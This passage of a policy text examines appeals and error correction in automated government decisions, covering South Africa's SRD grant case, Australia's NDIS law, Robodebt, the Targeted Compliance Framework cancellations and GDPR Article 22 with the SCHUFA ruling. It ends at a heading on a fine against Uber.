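Twala accepted that a programme of this size needs safeguards. He also rejected one of the campaigners' complaints, holding that the form could legitimately ask applicants how they had been supporting themselves. But he found the online-only rule, the database checks and the bank checks unreasonable and unfair. He also concluded that the state kept using the bank check in order to reduce the number of recipients and save money, a purpose the Treasury denies. The government estimated that more than 18.3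 million people had too little to live on, but it had budgeted for 10.5 million.

The ruling also required the state to let unsuccessful applicants present new information in their appeals (Fasken, *Breaking barriers high court declares SRD grant rules unconstitutional*, 2025). In March 2025 Twala himself gave the state permission to appeal. He said the case "deserves the attention of the Supreme Court of Appeal" (Damons, *Treasury and SASSA granted leave to appeal ruling on SRD grant*, 2025).

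That court heard the case on 25 August 2026. The government warned that expanding the grant as ordered could cost up to R139 billion a year. GroundUp reported that the judges asked whether the online system unfairly excluded people without phones, internet access or digital skills, and whether the state's kiosks and other help were enough. Lawyers for the Global Center on AI Governance, which joined the case to advise the court, argued that the country's data protection law limits purely automated decisions and guarantees people human intervention and a clear explanation.

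Three months later the court had still not ruled. In the meantime the government has extended the grant until March 2028, and the social development department says it cannot finish its policy on a permanent income grant until it knows the outcome. The old regulations have stayed in force for almost two years since the judgment against them, and such delay is a drawback of relying on courts to repair an automated system.

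### When an appeal repeats the check

The South African appeal process had some features of merits review. The tribunal was separate from the agency and could decide the case again, but it had no way to obtain new information about the applicant.

Such an appeal can still succeed if the state has since updated the database or the software misread an entry. The tribunal might also take a different view of the law and decide that a one-off gift isn't income. But a list of deposits doesn't show the tribunal which ones were gifts, so Twala's ruling that such gifts are not income is of little use to an appellant who can't prove that a payment was one.

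For mistakes about facts, which were the main complaint, the tribunal appeal was only a second run of the program. A fair test of any appeal is whether someone who tells the truth and has proof can change the outcome, and the funeral collector could not.

The state's lawyers conceded in the High Court that the appeal was too narrow and should become a complete rehearing with further evidence. Yet they also defended the database and bank checks by arguing that a wide appeal, which did not yet exist, could correct any errors. Twala noted another weakness in this defence, the long wait for an appeal, which would remain even after a reform.

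The results fit this picture, though the figures come from one side. *SRD grant battle reaches Supreme Court of Appeal* (Roberts, 2026) reports that the campaigners told the court that the tribunal rejected 99 per cent of appeals and that the databases wrongly excluded 33 per cent. They called these numbers a "massive red flag". A high rejection rate does not by itself prove injustice, because most of the appellants might have been ineligible. But if one appellant in three had a good case, a tribunal that allowed 1 per cent of appeals would have helped at most 3 per cent of the people it should have helped.

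The state could reply that a real appeal is impossible on this scale. In March 2023 the agency turned down 5.7 million applications. If one in ten of those people appealed with documents, and each appeal took an official 15 minutes, that month's refusals alone would take 142,500 hours, or about 950 full-time posts. This is a strong argument against leaving all the corrections to the appeal, but a weaker one for excluding evidence, because the agency could ask for it earlier. If the application form let people mark a deposit as a loan or a funeral collection, and asked for proof only when the answer would change the result, many of them would not need to appeal. Some would lie, so the agency would have to check a sample.

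### Judgement by computer in Australia's disability scheme

A South African tribunal with better evidence could check a deposit against a receipt, but a judgement made by a program is harder to review. Australia's National Disability Insurance Scheme (NDIS) pays for support for people with permanent and significant disability, and many of its decisions depend on what is reasonable for a particular person. In 2026 the government introduced a bill to change the scheme, and the Parliamentary Library's *Bills Digest No. 65, 2025–26* (2026) lists automated administrative decisions among the things the bill permits.

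According to iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making*, the bill lets computers go beyond calculation and make "evaluative determinations", which include exercising a discretion, making an evaluative judgement and forming a state of mind. Agencies elsewhere in the Australian government are supposed to get legal advice before they ask for the power to automate such decisions.

Ed Santow, a former human rights commissioner who now helps run the Human Technology Institute in Sydney, objected that the bill lacked safeguards for people whose basic rights were at stake and said that automated decisions would also be harder to review. The Human Technology Institute (2026) told a Senate committee that the bill contained "hidden limitations" on both internal and external review. It also discussed a power for the scheme's chief executive to substitute a different decision. Such a power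 can correct an obvious mistake quickly, but it is a weak replacement for an appeal if the participant cannot require the chief executive to use it.

Weisenberger (2026) writes in *Robodebt encore?* that the bill "removes the right of appeal". This claim is much stronger than the institute's and comes from a campaigning outlet. The two claims are easy to confuse, because a right of appeal can remain in law but lose most of its value. Suppose a program calculates that a man who uses a wheelchair needs 20 hours of help a week, but his occupational therapist says he needs 35. How much a tribunal can do for him depends on which part of the calculation the law leaves open to challenge.

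| What the law leaves open to the tribunal | What it can do about the 20 hours |
|---|---|
| Everything | Award 35 hours, or any other number the evidence supports |
| The facts, but not the formula | Correct a wrong answer about his mobility and accept the new result |
| Only whether the assessment was done properly | Send him back for another assessment, which may produce 20 hours again |

In the last two rows he can appeal, but nobody involved in the appeal can say that the formula misjudged him. When a decision depends on judgement, merits review exists largely to consider whether the person was misjudged.

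The government's case for the bill is financial. The Australian Government's *Revised Explanatory Memorandum* (2026) argues that the NDIS is growing faster than anyone foresaw when it began in 2013, and that unchecked growth endangers it for people who will need it later. SBS News' *NDIS reforms set to become law* (2026) reports that the May budget forecast A$37.8 billion in savings over four years, and that the bill largely kept the proposed cuts. This explains why the government wants to spend less, but not why a computer should exercise discretion.

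The agency that runs the NDIS gave a different reason in December 2025, when it announced a new way of planning people's support. Dubbo Photo News' *Dubbo mum petitions parliament as AI decision-making looms in NDIS* quotes its promise that the change would make planning "fairer, more consistent and easier". The agency also said that trained staff would always approve the plans. Earlier that month, the Guardian had reported on an internal briefing which suggested that computers would generate the plans and staff could not change them. The two statements are compatible, because an official can approve every plan without having the power to change any.

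In July the government agreed to several amendments, which the Australian Government's *Changes to the NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations) Bill* (2026) describes as strengthening safeguards and making the law clearer. More amendments followed in August. According to Weisenberger, the Senate passed the bill on 18 August and the lower house the next day, and it became law on 20 August 2026. Its effect now depends largely on which decisions the government automates under the new power. The Attorney-General is also preparing general rules for automated decisions by federal agencies, which could add the protections that critics said were missing, or could exclude the NDIS.

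### How few mistakes an appeal reaches

Even an excellent appeal corrects only the decisions that people bring to it. Suppose an agency wrongly refuses 5,000 claims. If 10 per cent of those people appeal and 80 per cent of them win, the number of corrected decisions is

5,000 × 0.10 × 0.80 = 400

which is 8 per cent of the mistakes. The other 4,600 stand, 4,500 of them because nobody appealed.

The formula also shows that an agency should focus on getting more wrongly refused people to appeal, because most of them never do. If every wrongly refused appellant won, the share of wrongful refusals corrected would rise from 8 to 10 per cent. If a clearer letter persuaded 30 per cent to appeal instead of 10, it would rise to 24 per cent.

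Extra levels of appeal can reduce the number of decisions that are corrected. Many systems require an internal review before the tribunal. Suppose 500 people could go straight to the tribunal and 80 per cent of them, or 400, would win. If they must go to internal review first and 40 per cent win there, 200 cases are settled early. But if half of the remaining 300 are too tired or discouraged to go on, only 150 reach the tribunal, where 80 per cent of them, or 120, win. The two levels together then correct 320 decisions instead of 400. Whether the earlier settlements justify this loss depends on how much sooner the 200 get their money.

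The success rate of appeals doesn't measure how many decisions are wrong, though agencies tend to quote it when it is low and their critics when it is high. The table compares three invented agencies that each refuse 20,000 claims. At each agency, 80 per cent of appeals against wrong refusals succeed, as do 5 per cent of appeals against correct refusals.

| | Agency A | Agency B | Agency C |
|---|---|---|---|
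| Wrong refusals | 5,000 (25%) | 1,000 (5%) | 5,000 (25%) |
| Appeals from people wrongly refused | 500 | 100 | 500 |
| Appeals from people rightly refused | 300 | 60 | 1,500 |
| Successful appeals | 415 | 83 | 475 |
| Success rate | 51.9% | 51.9% | 23.8% |

Appeals succeed at the same rate in agencies A and B, although A makes five times as many mistakes. Agencies A and C make the same number of mistakes, but C's success rate is less than half of A's because more people with weak cases appeal there, perhaps due to an easier form.

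Appeals also rarely reveal errors in the claimant's favour. If a program fails to count a payment someone received and so pays them too much, that person is unlikely to complain and often doesn't know about the error. Only a random sample of all decisions, including approvals, can show how many are wrong. Appeals are still worth reading, since ten successful ones about loans from relatives would have shown Nadia's agency where to look for errors.

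### What people regard as fair

Whether people appeal may depend partly on whether they expect a fair hearing. In *Having Your Day in Robot Court* (2022), Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia asked members of the public to rate the fairness of legal proceedings. They varied whether the judge was a person or an AI system, whether the party got a hearing, and how easy the decision was to interpret.

People generally thought proceedings before a human judge were fairer than those before a computer. But a hearing and an interpretable decision narrowed the gap, and in some comparisons people thought a computer that offered both was as fair as a human judge who offered neither. They seemed to prefer human judges more because they believed humans would be accurate and thorough than because they worried a computer wouldn't let them have their say. If so, some of that preference might fade as people come to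 believe the software is accurate, whether or not it is.

The kind of case also matters. *Perceptions of Justice By Algorithms* (Yalcin and colleagues, 2023) found that people trusted computer judges least in cases with emotional complications, even though they recognised that computers were quicker and cheaper. Disputes over a freight bill and over a disabled son's care may therefore call for different appeals, even if the software is equally good at both.

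In *What's the Appeal?* (2022), Lyons and colleagues asked participants to choose between ways of reviewing an algorithm's decision. Participants preferred a human reviewer, a chance to take part, and a quick answer. The South African appeal gave appellants little chance to take part, since they couldn't add anything to what they had already said. Participants' explanations of what made a review fair included a better chance of winning, so their ratings partly reflect self-interest.

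Participants in all these studies answered questions about invented cases, and none of the studies measured whether a process corrects mistakes. The 2026 experiments by Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues, in which even minimal human review mostly closed the gap in perceived fairness, suggest that an agency could satisfy the public by having a person sign each rejected appeal, even though the person with the funeral money would still lose. A more useful experiment would give volunteers a wrong refusal and the evidence to disprove it, send them through different kinds of appeal, and record both how fair they found the process and how many got the right result.

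### Software inside the appeal body

Some appeal bodies have backlogs and want to use language models to clear them. In September 2024, Gizmodo reported that Nevada planned to do this for unemployment benefit appeals. A person who loses a claim there can have a hearing before a referee. Under the plan, a system built with Google's technology would analyse the transcript of the hearing and recommend a decision, which the referee would review. Officials hoped that writing a ruling would take as little as five minutes in some cases, instead of several hours. They said a person would review every ruling before it was issued.

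Shorter waits matter to people without wages. The referee has also heard the witnesses, unlike most reviewers of automated decisions. But a one-hour hearing produces a transcript of perhaps 9,000 words, which takes more than half an hour to read. A referee who finishes reviewing a draft in five minutes must be relying on memory or on the software's account of the testimony. That is risky with several hearings a day, because a false detail in a fluent draft can easily sound familiar.

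A mistake at this point is unusually hard to undo because Nevada's courts cannot replace the referee's view of the facts with their own, a lawyer from Nevada Legal Services told Gizmodo. If a draft includes a statement that the claimant never made, and the referee adopts it, the next court may have to treat it as established. The tribunal is often the last place where anyone examines the facts, so a program's summary of them needs an especially careful check there. Nobody appears to have published how often Nevada's referees change the drafts.

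The US Social Security Administration has used software to check decisions written by people. *Government by Algorithm* (Engstrom and colleagues, 2020) describes a program called Insight that scans draft rulings on disability benefits and flags possible errors before the rulings are issued. For example, it can flag a draft that directs a claimant to a kind of work it also finds her unable to do. The judge or staff lawyer still writes the decision, and a false alarm takes only the time needed to check it.

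Nevada could get some of the same protection by changing the order of work. The referee could write the findings of fact in a few sentences straight after the hearing, and the model could then draft the rest of the ruling around them. This would save less time, but the facts in the ruling would come from the person who heard the evidence.

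## Correcting the same error in every case

If Nadia wins her appeal, she gets her money for March, but the same program may reject her claim again if her brother helps with another month's rent. How easily the agency can correct the mistake for everyone else depends partly on whether a program or an official made it.

### Two ways to make 30,000 mistakes

Suppose an agency has to decide a million claims. It could use a program with one coding error, which affects the 3 per cent of claimants who have to repay some of the money they received. Or it could use a thousand officials who decide a thousand claims each and who get 3 per cent of them wrong, independently of one another. The expected number of wrong decisions is the same:

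1,000,000 × 0.03 = 1,000 × (1,000 × 0.03) = 30,000

A random sample of 100 claims would contain at least one of these mistakes about 95 per cent of the time, whether officials or the program made them. If the mistake is an official's misreading of a date, finding it doesn't help the agency find the other 29,999. Staff would have to reread all million files, which at 15 minutes each would take nearly 140 people a year. If the program has counted a loan as income, a programmer can look for the faulty rule. A single search may then list everybody the rule affected, and correcting it protects all later claimants from the same mistake.

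But the program's mistakes are worse for the people they affect. Suppose the same million people claim every month for a year. With the officials, about 31 per cent of claimants would get at least one wrong decision, but only about one in 200 would get more than two. The program would make the same number of mistakes in total, but could refuse the same 30,000 people all 12 times.

A single search can find every affected case only if the database contains the relevant fact. The mistake arose because Nadia's agency never recorded which payments were loans. It could list everyone whose payments from private individuals took them over the limit, but would then have to ask each of them whether the money was a loan.

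### From detection to repayment

Correcting an error in every case takes six steps, and some are easier with one design than with another.

| Step | End-to-end program | Component system | What officials with an override add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect the error | Compare outcomes with whole files | Also check the result of each step | Several overrides for the same reason point to a fault |
| Trace it to a component | There are no separate components to inspect | Look for the first wrong result in the chain | Their written reasons may name the cause |
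| Stop the wrong decisions | Switch off the program or hold its outcomes | Hold only the cases that depend on the faulty step | They can decide the held cases by hand |
| Repair the fault | Change or retrain the program and test all of it | Change one step, then test it and its connections | They may need new instructions too |
| Find past cases | Run the old files again and compare the outcomes | Search the stored results of the faulty step | They may have corrected some cases already |
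| Reopen and repay | Depends mainly on the law and the budget | The same, but the records may show what each person lost | They can decide cases that need judgement |

An override can also hide an error. If caseworkers corrected every loan error they noticed without reporting it, complaints would fall but the program would keep making the same mistake.

Stopping a program is harder when it also pays people. If Nadia's agency switched its program off, it would stop the wrongful refusals but also the rightful payments. With separate components, the agency could keep paying claimants who are under the limit and hold only the refusals that depend on money from a private individual.

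### Robodebt's average fortnight

Australia's Robodebt scheme shows that an agency can keep making an easily traced error for a long time. *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary of the public inquiry published by the banking regulator APRA, explains that the Department of Human Services designed the scheme to recover overpaid benefits going back to the 2010–11 financial year. The scheme compared the income people had reported with figures from the tax office. Benefits depended on people's income in each fortnight, which the department estimated by "income averaging", spreading a longer period's earnings evenly over its fortnights.

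Tom, an invented example, works for the first half of a year and is unemployed for the second. He earns A$2,000 in each of the first 13 fortnights, or A$26,000 in all. While he is out of work, he claims a benefit of A$500 a fortnight, which falls by 50 cents for every dollar he earns above A$100 in that fortnight. These rules are simpler than the real ones, but the method is the same. Averaging spreads his A$26,000 evenly over the year's 26 fortnights, as if he had earned A$1,000 in each.

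| Tom's 13 fortnights on benefit | What happened | What averaging assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Income per fortnight | A$0 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit due per fortnight | A$500 | A$50 |
| Benefit due in total | A$6,500 | A$650 |
| Benefit he received | A$6,500 | A$6,500 |
| "Debt" | A$0 | A$5,850 |

Tom reported his income correctly and owes nothing. Averaging works for someone who earns the same amount every fortnight, but people who move in and out of work seldom do. Tom could disprove the debt with his payslips, if he still had them when the letter arrived years later. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* describes people who could not respond to the letters because of disadvantage, disability or distress. Like Michigan's fraud detection system, Robodebt treated a mismatch between two sets of data as grounds for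 a finding against the person.

Between July 2015 and November 2019 the government raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business. It collected more than A$750 million of this from 381,000 people (The New Daily, 2023), an average of almost A$2,000 each.

### Tribunal rulings that helped one person at a time

Some of these people appealed and won. Bill Shorten, the minister who later dealt with the aftermath, told parliament that from 2016 the Administrative Appeals Tribunal had questioned the legal basis for averaging (*Questions on the Robodebt Royal Commission*). Shorten was attacking his political opponents, but the inquiry also criticised the response to these rulings. In 2017 a tribunal member, Terry Carney, ruled against the method. The department did not appeal against his decisions or similar ones that followed. The Canberra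 Times reports that the Royal Commission found the department "felt free to reject the reasoning" and carried on averaging.

A tribunal ruling of this kind settled one person's debt. If the department had appealed to the tribunal's second tier, the cases would have become public, and other people with averaged debts could have learned that the method was open to challenge. The department avoided that publicity at little cost by accepting each defeat. If a thousand people had each won an appeal over a A$2,000 debt, it would have lost A$2 million, less than 0.3 per cent of what it collected. Since few people appeal, it could expect to keep most of the rest.

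One tribunal member can be wrong about the law, so an agency should not have to change its practice nationwide after every defeat. But an agency that disagrees with a ruling on its method could be required either to appeal or to apply the ruling to everyone. The Royal Commission made several recommendations to stop officials from ignoring relevant tribunal decisions, though a duty to read those decisions would be weaker than a duty to appeal or apply them.

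Officials saw the legal problem before Robodebt began. According to LSJ, a magazine for lawyers, the Department of Social Services told the Department of Human Services in January and February 2015 that the plan might need new legislation. The proposal that reached Cabinet did not disclose the plan to use averaging, and the Royal Commission found the proposal misleading. Better error detection alone would therefore have achieved little. The formula was also simple enough for any official to check on paper, so the delay was not due to difficulty in tracing the fault.

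The scheme continued until November 2019, when the government announced that it would stop raising debts based solely on averaging. Later that month the Federal Court declared a debt based on averaging unlawful, and a settlement worth A$1.2 billion followed in 2020. The Royal Commission reported in July 2023 and called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal", as quoted in the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*.

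SBS reports that Commissioner Catherine Holmes thought a further compensation scheme would be too complex and suggested raising benefit rates instead. Higher rates would help people who receive benefits now, but not someone like Tom if he has since found steady work.

### The change from "must" to "may"

The error in Australia's Targeted Compliance Framework began with a change in the law. Since 2018 the framework has governed what happens when job seekers miss compulsory tasks such as appointments and job applications. People who kept missing them entered a "penalty zone", where they lost their benefit after a third failure without a reasonable excuse. They then had to wait four weeks and apply again.

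Until April 2022 the statute said that the decision-maker "must" cancel the payment in such a case. Parliament then changed the word to "may". An official who found no reasonable excuse now also had to consider whether cancellation was the right response, for example when someone had missed a morning appointment but turned up later the same day. In pseudo-code, the difference is small:

```
What the software did before and after the change:
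if reasonable_excuse is "no":
    cancel the payment

What the law required from 8 April 2022:
if reasonable_excuse is "no":
    ask an official whether to cancel the payment
```

Nobody changed the software or told officials about the extra decision. An official still considered the excuse and recorded the failure, and the program then cancelled the payment immediately. The official was involved only in the step before the one where the law now required judgement.

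The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) traces this to a misunderstanding inside the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR). Its policy staff thought the amendment would support existing practice and assumed that the department's lawyers knew about the automation. The lawyers, who considered the amendment "never designed to support automation", assumed that the policy staff understood it. In April 2021, Services Australia, which pays the benefits, asked about the removal of "must" and called a meeting "critically important". The department replied that the bill was not meant to change any processes, and the agency raised no further concerns.

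| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 8 April 2022 | The discretion takes effect |
| September 2023 | Outside lawyers notice the problem while advising the department on something else |
| March 2024 | The department receives draft legal advice |
| 4 July 2024 | The department's secretary pauses these cancellations |
| 27 November 2024 | The department briefs the Ombudsman |
| 26 February 2025 | The secretary tells a Senate committee that the error may have affected 964 people |
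| 5 June 2025 | The department starts contacting them |

The error went unnoticed for about 17 months, and the department took almost ten more months to stop it. If the 985 unlawful cancellations were spread evenly over the period, roughly 350 came after the discovery. The Ombudsman was not sure that the department should have paused cancellations in September 2023, but thought the draft advice of March 2024 gave the department enough reason to do so. After the pause, another 45 people automatically lost their payments under a related provision, which the department did not pause until September 2024.

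Both agencies had quality checks, but none found the fault. The department tested whether the software followed its "business rules", the instructions staff had written for programmers. The software did, but the rules no longer matched the statute. Services Australia looked for decisions that legislation did not support, but its staff assumed the automated cancellations were lawful.

Fixes for two earlier errors in the same system, which had kept people in the penalty zone for too long, introduced a third error that wrongly imposed 99 penalties on 73 people. In June 2025 a review by the consultancy Deloitte found the whole system increasingly unstable and could give no assurance that its decisions were sound. An agency can reduce the risk that a fix will introduce new errors by running a few months of old cases through both versions of the program and having someone read every case whose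 result has changed.

### What the department owed 964 people

Once the department knew what to look for, it could identify everyone whose payment the program had cancelled under this provision. Working out what to pay them was harder because the missing step was a judgement. Although a computer can recalculate Tom's debt from his payslips, it cannot establish what an official would have decided in these cases in 2022.

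The department tried to answer that question for each person. DEWR's *Compensation for Detriment caused by Defective Administration*, a manual for the staff reviewing the cases, required them to ask whether an official using the discretion would probably have left the payment in place. They considered homelessness, illness, domestic violence and other circumstances, including facts unknown at the time. If they thought an official would have cancelled the payment anyway, the person got nothing unless new information changed their minds. Ordinary social security law offered no practical remedy because it limits how far back the government can pay arrears. The department therefore used a separate compensation scheme, which requires an individual assessment.

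By 1 December 2025 the reviewers had recommended compensation for 651 people, and 604 had received a total of A$872,963.80, an average of about A$1,445 each. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Fairness in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025), which reports these figures, judged the approach neither fair nor reasonable. People had to find evidence from as much as three years earlier because of the government's error. The first letter did not tell them when the government had cancelled their payment, and anyone with further losses, such as a late fee on a bill, had to make a second claim. About 46 per cent of those affected were Aboriginal or Torres Strait Islander people, and 24 per cent had a recorded vulnerability such as mental illness or homelessness.

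Paying everyone four weeks of benefit would have been simpler. At the average amount recommended, it would have cost about A$450,000 more, minus whatever the department saved on reviews. Some people would have received money that a lawful decision might have denied them. But the department had cancelled all these payments unlawfully, and it seems fairer for the government to bear that uncertainty than for people who had already lost a month's income.

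The 964 cases now look like the smaller part of the problem. DEWR's *Compensation for cancellation of income support payments under the Targeted Compliance Framework* offers compensation to two other groups. The first lost payments for refusing or leaving a job between April 2022 and December 2025, again possibly without the proper use of discretion. The second lost payments between December 2020 and December 2025 for failing to get back in touch within four weeks. The program generally started counting the four weeks too early, which according to the Ombudsman gave people two fewer days to make contact.

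The department can find early cancellations just by comparing dates, but it is not paying the people affected automatically. Since October 2026 it has been emailing those most likely to qualify, in batches, and inviting them to apply. It needs some information from them, such as the cost of an overdue bill, though a written statement will usually be enough for the lost benefit itself. But people who found an appeal too difficult may not apply for compensation either. The department could pay the lost benefit wherever its records are clear and ask for applications only for other losses.

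There is no agreed total for these groups. In *Advocacy organisations alarmed by return of Centrelink payment cancellations* (The Antipoverty Centre, 2026), a statement by five organisations, Economic Justice Australia estimates from its own analysis that the government illegally cancelled the payments of roughly 310,000 people. Some of those people may not qualify for compensation.

On 26 October 2026, the department restarted cancellations for failing to get back in touch and suspensions for refusing work, according to DEWR. The five organisations objected that it had not shown how it would prevent further unlawful decisions. Cancellations for repeated failures, the kind that affected the 964 people, remain on hold until early 2027. In *Update on work to return the Targeted Compliance Framework to lawful administration*, Simon Duggan, the department's secretary, promises human involvement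 where the law requires discretion. Adding a step to the software won't be enough to keep that promise, because the officials who recorded failures before 2024 didn't exercise the discretion either.

### What quality reviews measure

Agencies often rely on quality reviews to catch errors that appeals miss. One of the best tests of such a review comes from the US Board of Veterans' Appeals, which hears disputes over benefits for former soldiers. For nearly 15 years the Board randomly selected 5 to 10 per cent of its judges' draft decisions for a team of lawyers to check. If the lawyers found a legal error, they wrote to the judge, who could correct the draft before the Board issued it.

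Because cases were randomly selected for checking, later differences between checked and unchecked cases should reflect the checking. Ho, Handan-Nader and colleagues, in *Quality Review of Mass Adjudication*, used records of almost 600,000 cases and found that checking had no appreciable effect on appeals or reversals. This is strong evidence against assuming that a review works, though it doesn't rule out that one could.

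The Board meanwhile reported that 94 per cent of its decisions were accurate, a figure that David Ames and his co-authors on the study considered misleading. In a Stanford University article that Medical Xpress (2019) republished, Ames said that talented lawyers had spent their time "producing an essentially arbitrary number". An agency can raise its reported accuracy by narrowing what it counts as an error. Suppose 150 of 1,000 drafts have flaws serious enough for a court to send the case back, but the reviewers count only the 60 worst. The reported accuracy is then 94 per cent, although only 85 per cent of the drafts are sound. Ho and Marcus argue in *When the VA misrepresents performance, veterans suffer* that the programme gave the Board no incentive to improve.

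Even a perfect review of this kind would have had a limited direct effect. If reviewers read 10 per cent of drafts and corrected every error in them, an overall error rate of 15 per cent would fall only to 13.5 per cent. The larger benefit has to come from changing how people decide the other 90 per cent of cases. A later audit by the GAO, which investigates US government agencies for Congress, found that the Board still checked a random sample every month and monitored how courts ruled on its decisions. But the Board had not fully assessed the causes of common errors, so it lacked some of the information it needed to prevent them.

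With software, reviewing one sampled case can lead to a correction for everyone, provided the reviewer uses the right standard. All 985 cancellations under the Australian provision had the same defect. A lawyer could have found it by checking any one of them against the current statute and looking for the official's reasons for cancelling, because there were none. Checking a larger sample against the department's business rules would have revealed no error.

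An agency could add a few cases from every type of outcome, including approvals and rare results, to its random sample. A lawyer could then check each path through the program against the law. The reviewer should record the step where each error arose, because the agency can't tell what to repair from the error rate alone.

### Australia's planned rules

Australia's Attorney-General is preparing general rules for automated decisions in response to a recommendation of the Royal Commission. The Attorney-General's Department has issued a consultation paper, but the rules are not yet law, so they do not require any agency to monitor its systems or reopen past decisions.

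Job seekers should have had their own protections long ago. The 2022 Act that changed "must" to "may" also required the employment department's secretary to issue a Digital Protections Framework. After the Royal Commission reported, the department paused its draft to keep it consistent with the Attorney-General's general rules. The Commonwealth Ombudsman objected that the secretary could have issued the framework and revised it later. The department consulted the public on a draft in September 2026, more than four years after the Act, and has not yet issued the framework.

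The Act requires that framework to address natural justice, human rights, transparency, freedom from bias, privacy and accessibility. An earlier draft would also have required the secretary to take reasonable steps to ensure quality checks on the design of technology. The Act's list does not expressly mention reopening past decisions. But because of the limit on arrears, monitoring alone would have left the 964 people dependent on a discretionary compensation scheme.

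Robodebt and the Targeted Compliance Framework suggest several duties that the general rules could contain.

| Possible duty | Robodebt | Targeted Compliance Framework |
|---|---|---|
| Compare the software with the statute whenever either changes | Little help, since officials knew of the legal problem in 2015 | Could have prevented the error in April 2022 |
| Appeal against a ruling on the agency's method or apply it to everyone | Could have ended averaging about two years earlier | Little help, since outside lawyers found the fault |
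| Pause penalties soon after credible legal advice | Could have stopped the scheme early | Could have stopped cancellations months earlier |
| Reopen affected cases without an application, despite limits on arrears | Could have reached people who never appealed | Could have reached people who don't answer an invitation |

A duty to pause would need limits, because lawyers disagree and early advice may be wrong. An agency that wrongly pauses a penalty pays some people for longer than it should, but wrongly pausing a benefit may leave people unable to buy food. The duty could therefore cover decisions that take money away, except where an official has read the file and given reasons.

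## Which step counts as the decision, and who answers for it

A duty to pause penalties could exempt those decided by an official, but someone would then have to establish whether an official really made the decision. Suppose Nadia's agency adds a fraud check. A company's software gives her file a risk score of 82 out of 100, a rule turns every score above 80 into a recommendation to refuse, and a caseworker signs the refusal. EU data protection law probably gives her no right to an explanation if the signature counts as the decision, because a person then decided her claim. If the score counts as the decision, she has that right, and the company that calculated the score may owe her the explanation.

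### What Article 22 covers

The main European rule on this is Article 22 of the GDPR. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining automated decision-making*, traces it to a French law of January 1978, which barred court decisions that assess human behaviour from resting solely on automated processing. Article 22 extends the idea well beyond courts. It applies if there is a decision about a person, the decision is based solely on automated processing, and it has legal effects or "similarly significantly" affects the person.

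Refusing a social benefit has a legal effect, so Nadia's case meets the last condition. Most disputes are about the word "solely". In their 2017 guidelines, Europe's data protection authorities wrote that human involvement must be meaningful, "not a token review". They expect the reviewer to consider the relevant data and to have the authority and competence to change the outcome. If a caseworker signs whatever the system recommends, the decision still falls under Article 22.

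The article gives people a right "not to be subject to" such decisions, which could mean that Nadia has to object before it protects her. That would be little help to someone who doesn't know that a program refused her claim. The authorities instead read the article as a prohibition that applies whether or not anyone objects, and the EU's Court of Justice has since taken the same view.

An organisation may still fully automate a decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if the person explicitly consents, or if EU or national law authorises it. A benefit agency will normally need a law, because Nadia has no contract with it and can hardly consent freely when she needs the money. If the decision relies on a contract or consent, Article 22 guarantees human intervention, a chance to give one's view and a way to contest the decision. A law authorising the decision about Nadia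 must also contain suitable safeguards, but the legislature chooses which ones.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 in its Digital Omnibus package. The new text would list the conditions under which solely automated decisions are allowed, and would let a company rely on the contract exception even where a person could have made the decision. Lenders and online platforms would benefit most, while an agency that relies on a statute would be little affected. Rijo wrote in October 2026 that the Commission had "tried to change" the reading of the article as a prohibition, and he still describes the rule in its original form.

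### When the score is the decision

In December 2023, the Court of Justice ruled on a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts. A woman whose loan application had failed after the lender received her score asked SCHUFA how it had calculated it. SCHUFA outlined its method in general terms but treated the weight of each factor as a trade secret. It also argued that the lender had made the decision and that SCHUFA had only supplied information.

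In this ruling, C-634/21, the court held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if the organisation that receives the score "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. Otherwise, the lender would be responsible for the refusal but couldn't explain the score, because it didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated it, and SCHUFA, which did know, would not have to tell anyone.

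The same reasoning could apply to the company that scored Nadia's file. It is weaker when an agency calculates the score itself, since the agency then has all the information it needs to explain the refusal. Austria's Supreme Administrative Court nevertheless applied the ruling to a public body later the same month. The public employment service had developed a program to estimate people's chances of finding work, and its advisers were to consult it when deciding what help to offer. The court held that the estimate could itself be the decision, depending on how far it determined what the advisers did.

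Neither court set a threshold for drawing "strongly" on a score. In the SCHUFA case, the referring German court said that lenders refused almost every consumer loan when the applicant's score was low. But officials may also agree with a score because they read the file and independently reached the same conclusion. An agency could test how much the score influences its caseworkers by showing them the same files with different scores. If they refuse 90 per cent of the files when the score is 82 and 20 per cent when it is 40, the agency can hardly claim that its caseworkers decide. If the figures are 32 and 28 per cent, the score has little influence.

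### Decisions made in several stages

Two years before the ruling, Binns and Veale's *Is That Your Final Decision?* (2021) described five complications that arise when a process has both manual and automated stages.

One of them is selective automation. Nadia's agency might send claims between 850 and 950 euros to caseworkers and let the software decide the rest. The agency could then truthfully say that its caseworkers handle thousands of claims a year, even though nobody has looked at Nadia's 1,050-euro claim. Under Article 22, it makes more sense to ask whether a person took part in her case than whether people take part in the process as a whole.

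The effects of a stage can also vary from person to person. If the program approves nine claims and refuses the tenth, its output is clearly significant for the tenth claimant. But if only refusals count as significant, the agency doesn't know whom Article 22 protects until the program has run, so it can't involve a person beforehand.

An early stage can also settle the outcome before an official sees the case. Suppose software selects 20 of 200 applicants for a grant, and an official carefully interviews all 20 and chooses ten. The official makes a real choice among the 20, but the software alone rejected the other 180, and careful interviews don't change those rejections.

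The other two complications are determining which stage in the chain counts as the decision, and the risk that lawyers who concentrate on the last stage will overlook the earlier ones. Binns and Veale doubted that courts and regulators could derive clear and consistent rules for many realistic systems. The SCHUFA ruling helps with the 180 rejected applicants because it allows an early stage to count as the decision, but the court didn't say what happens when several stages qualify. A practical approach would be to ask whether each stage takes something away from a particular person, or rules something out for them, that no later stage can restore.

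### The fine on Uber

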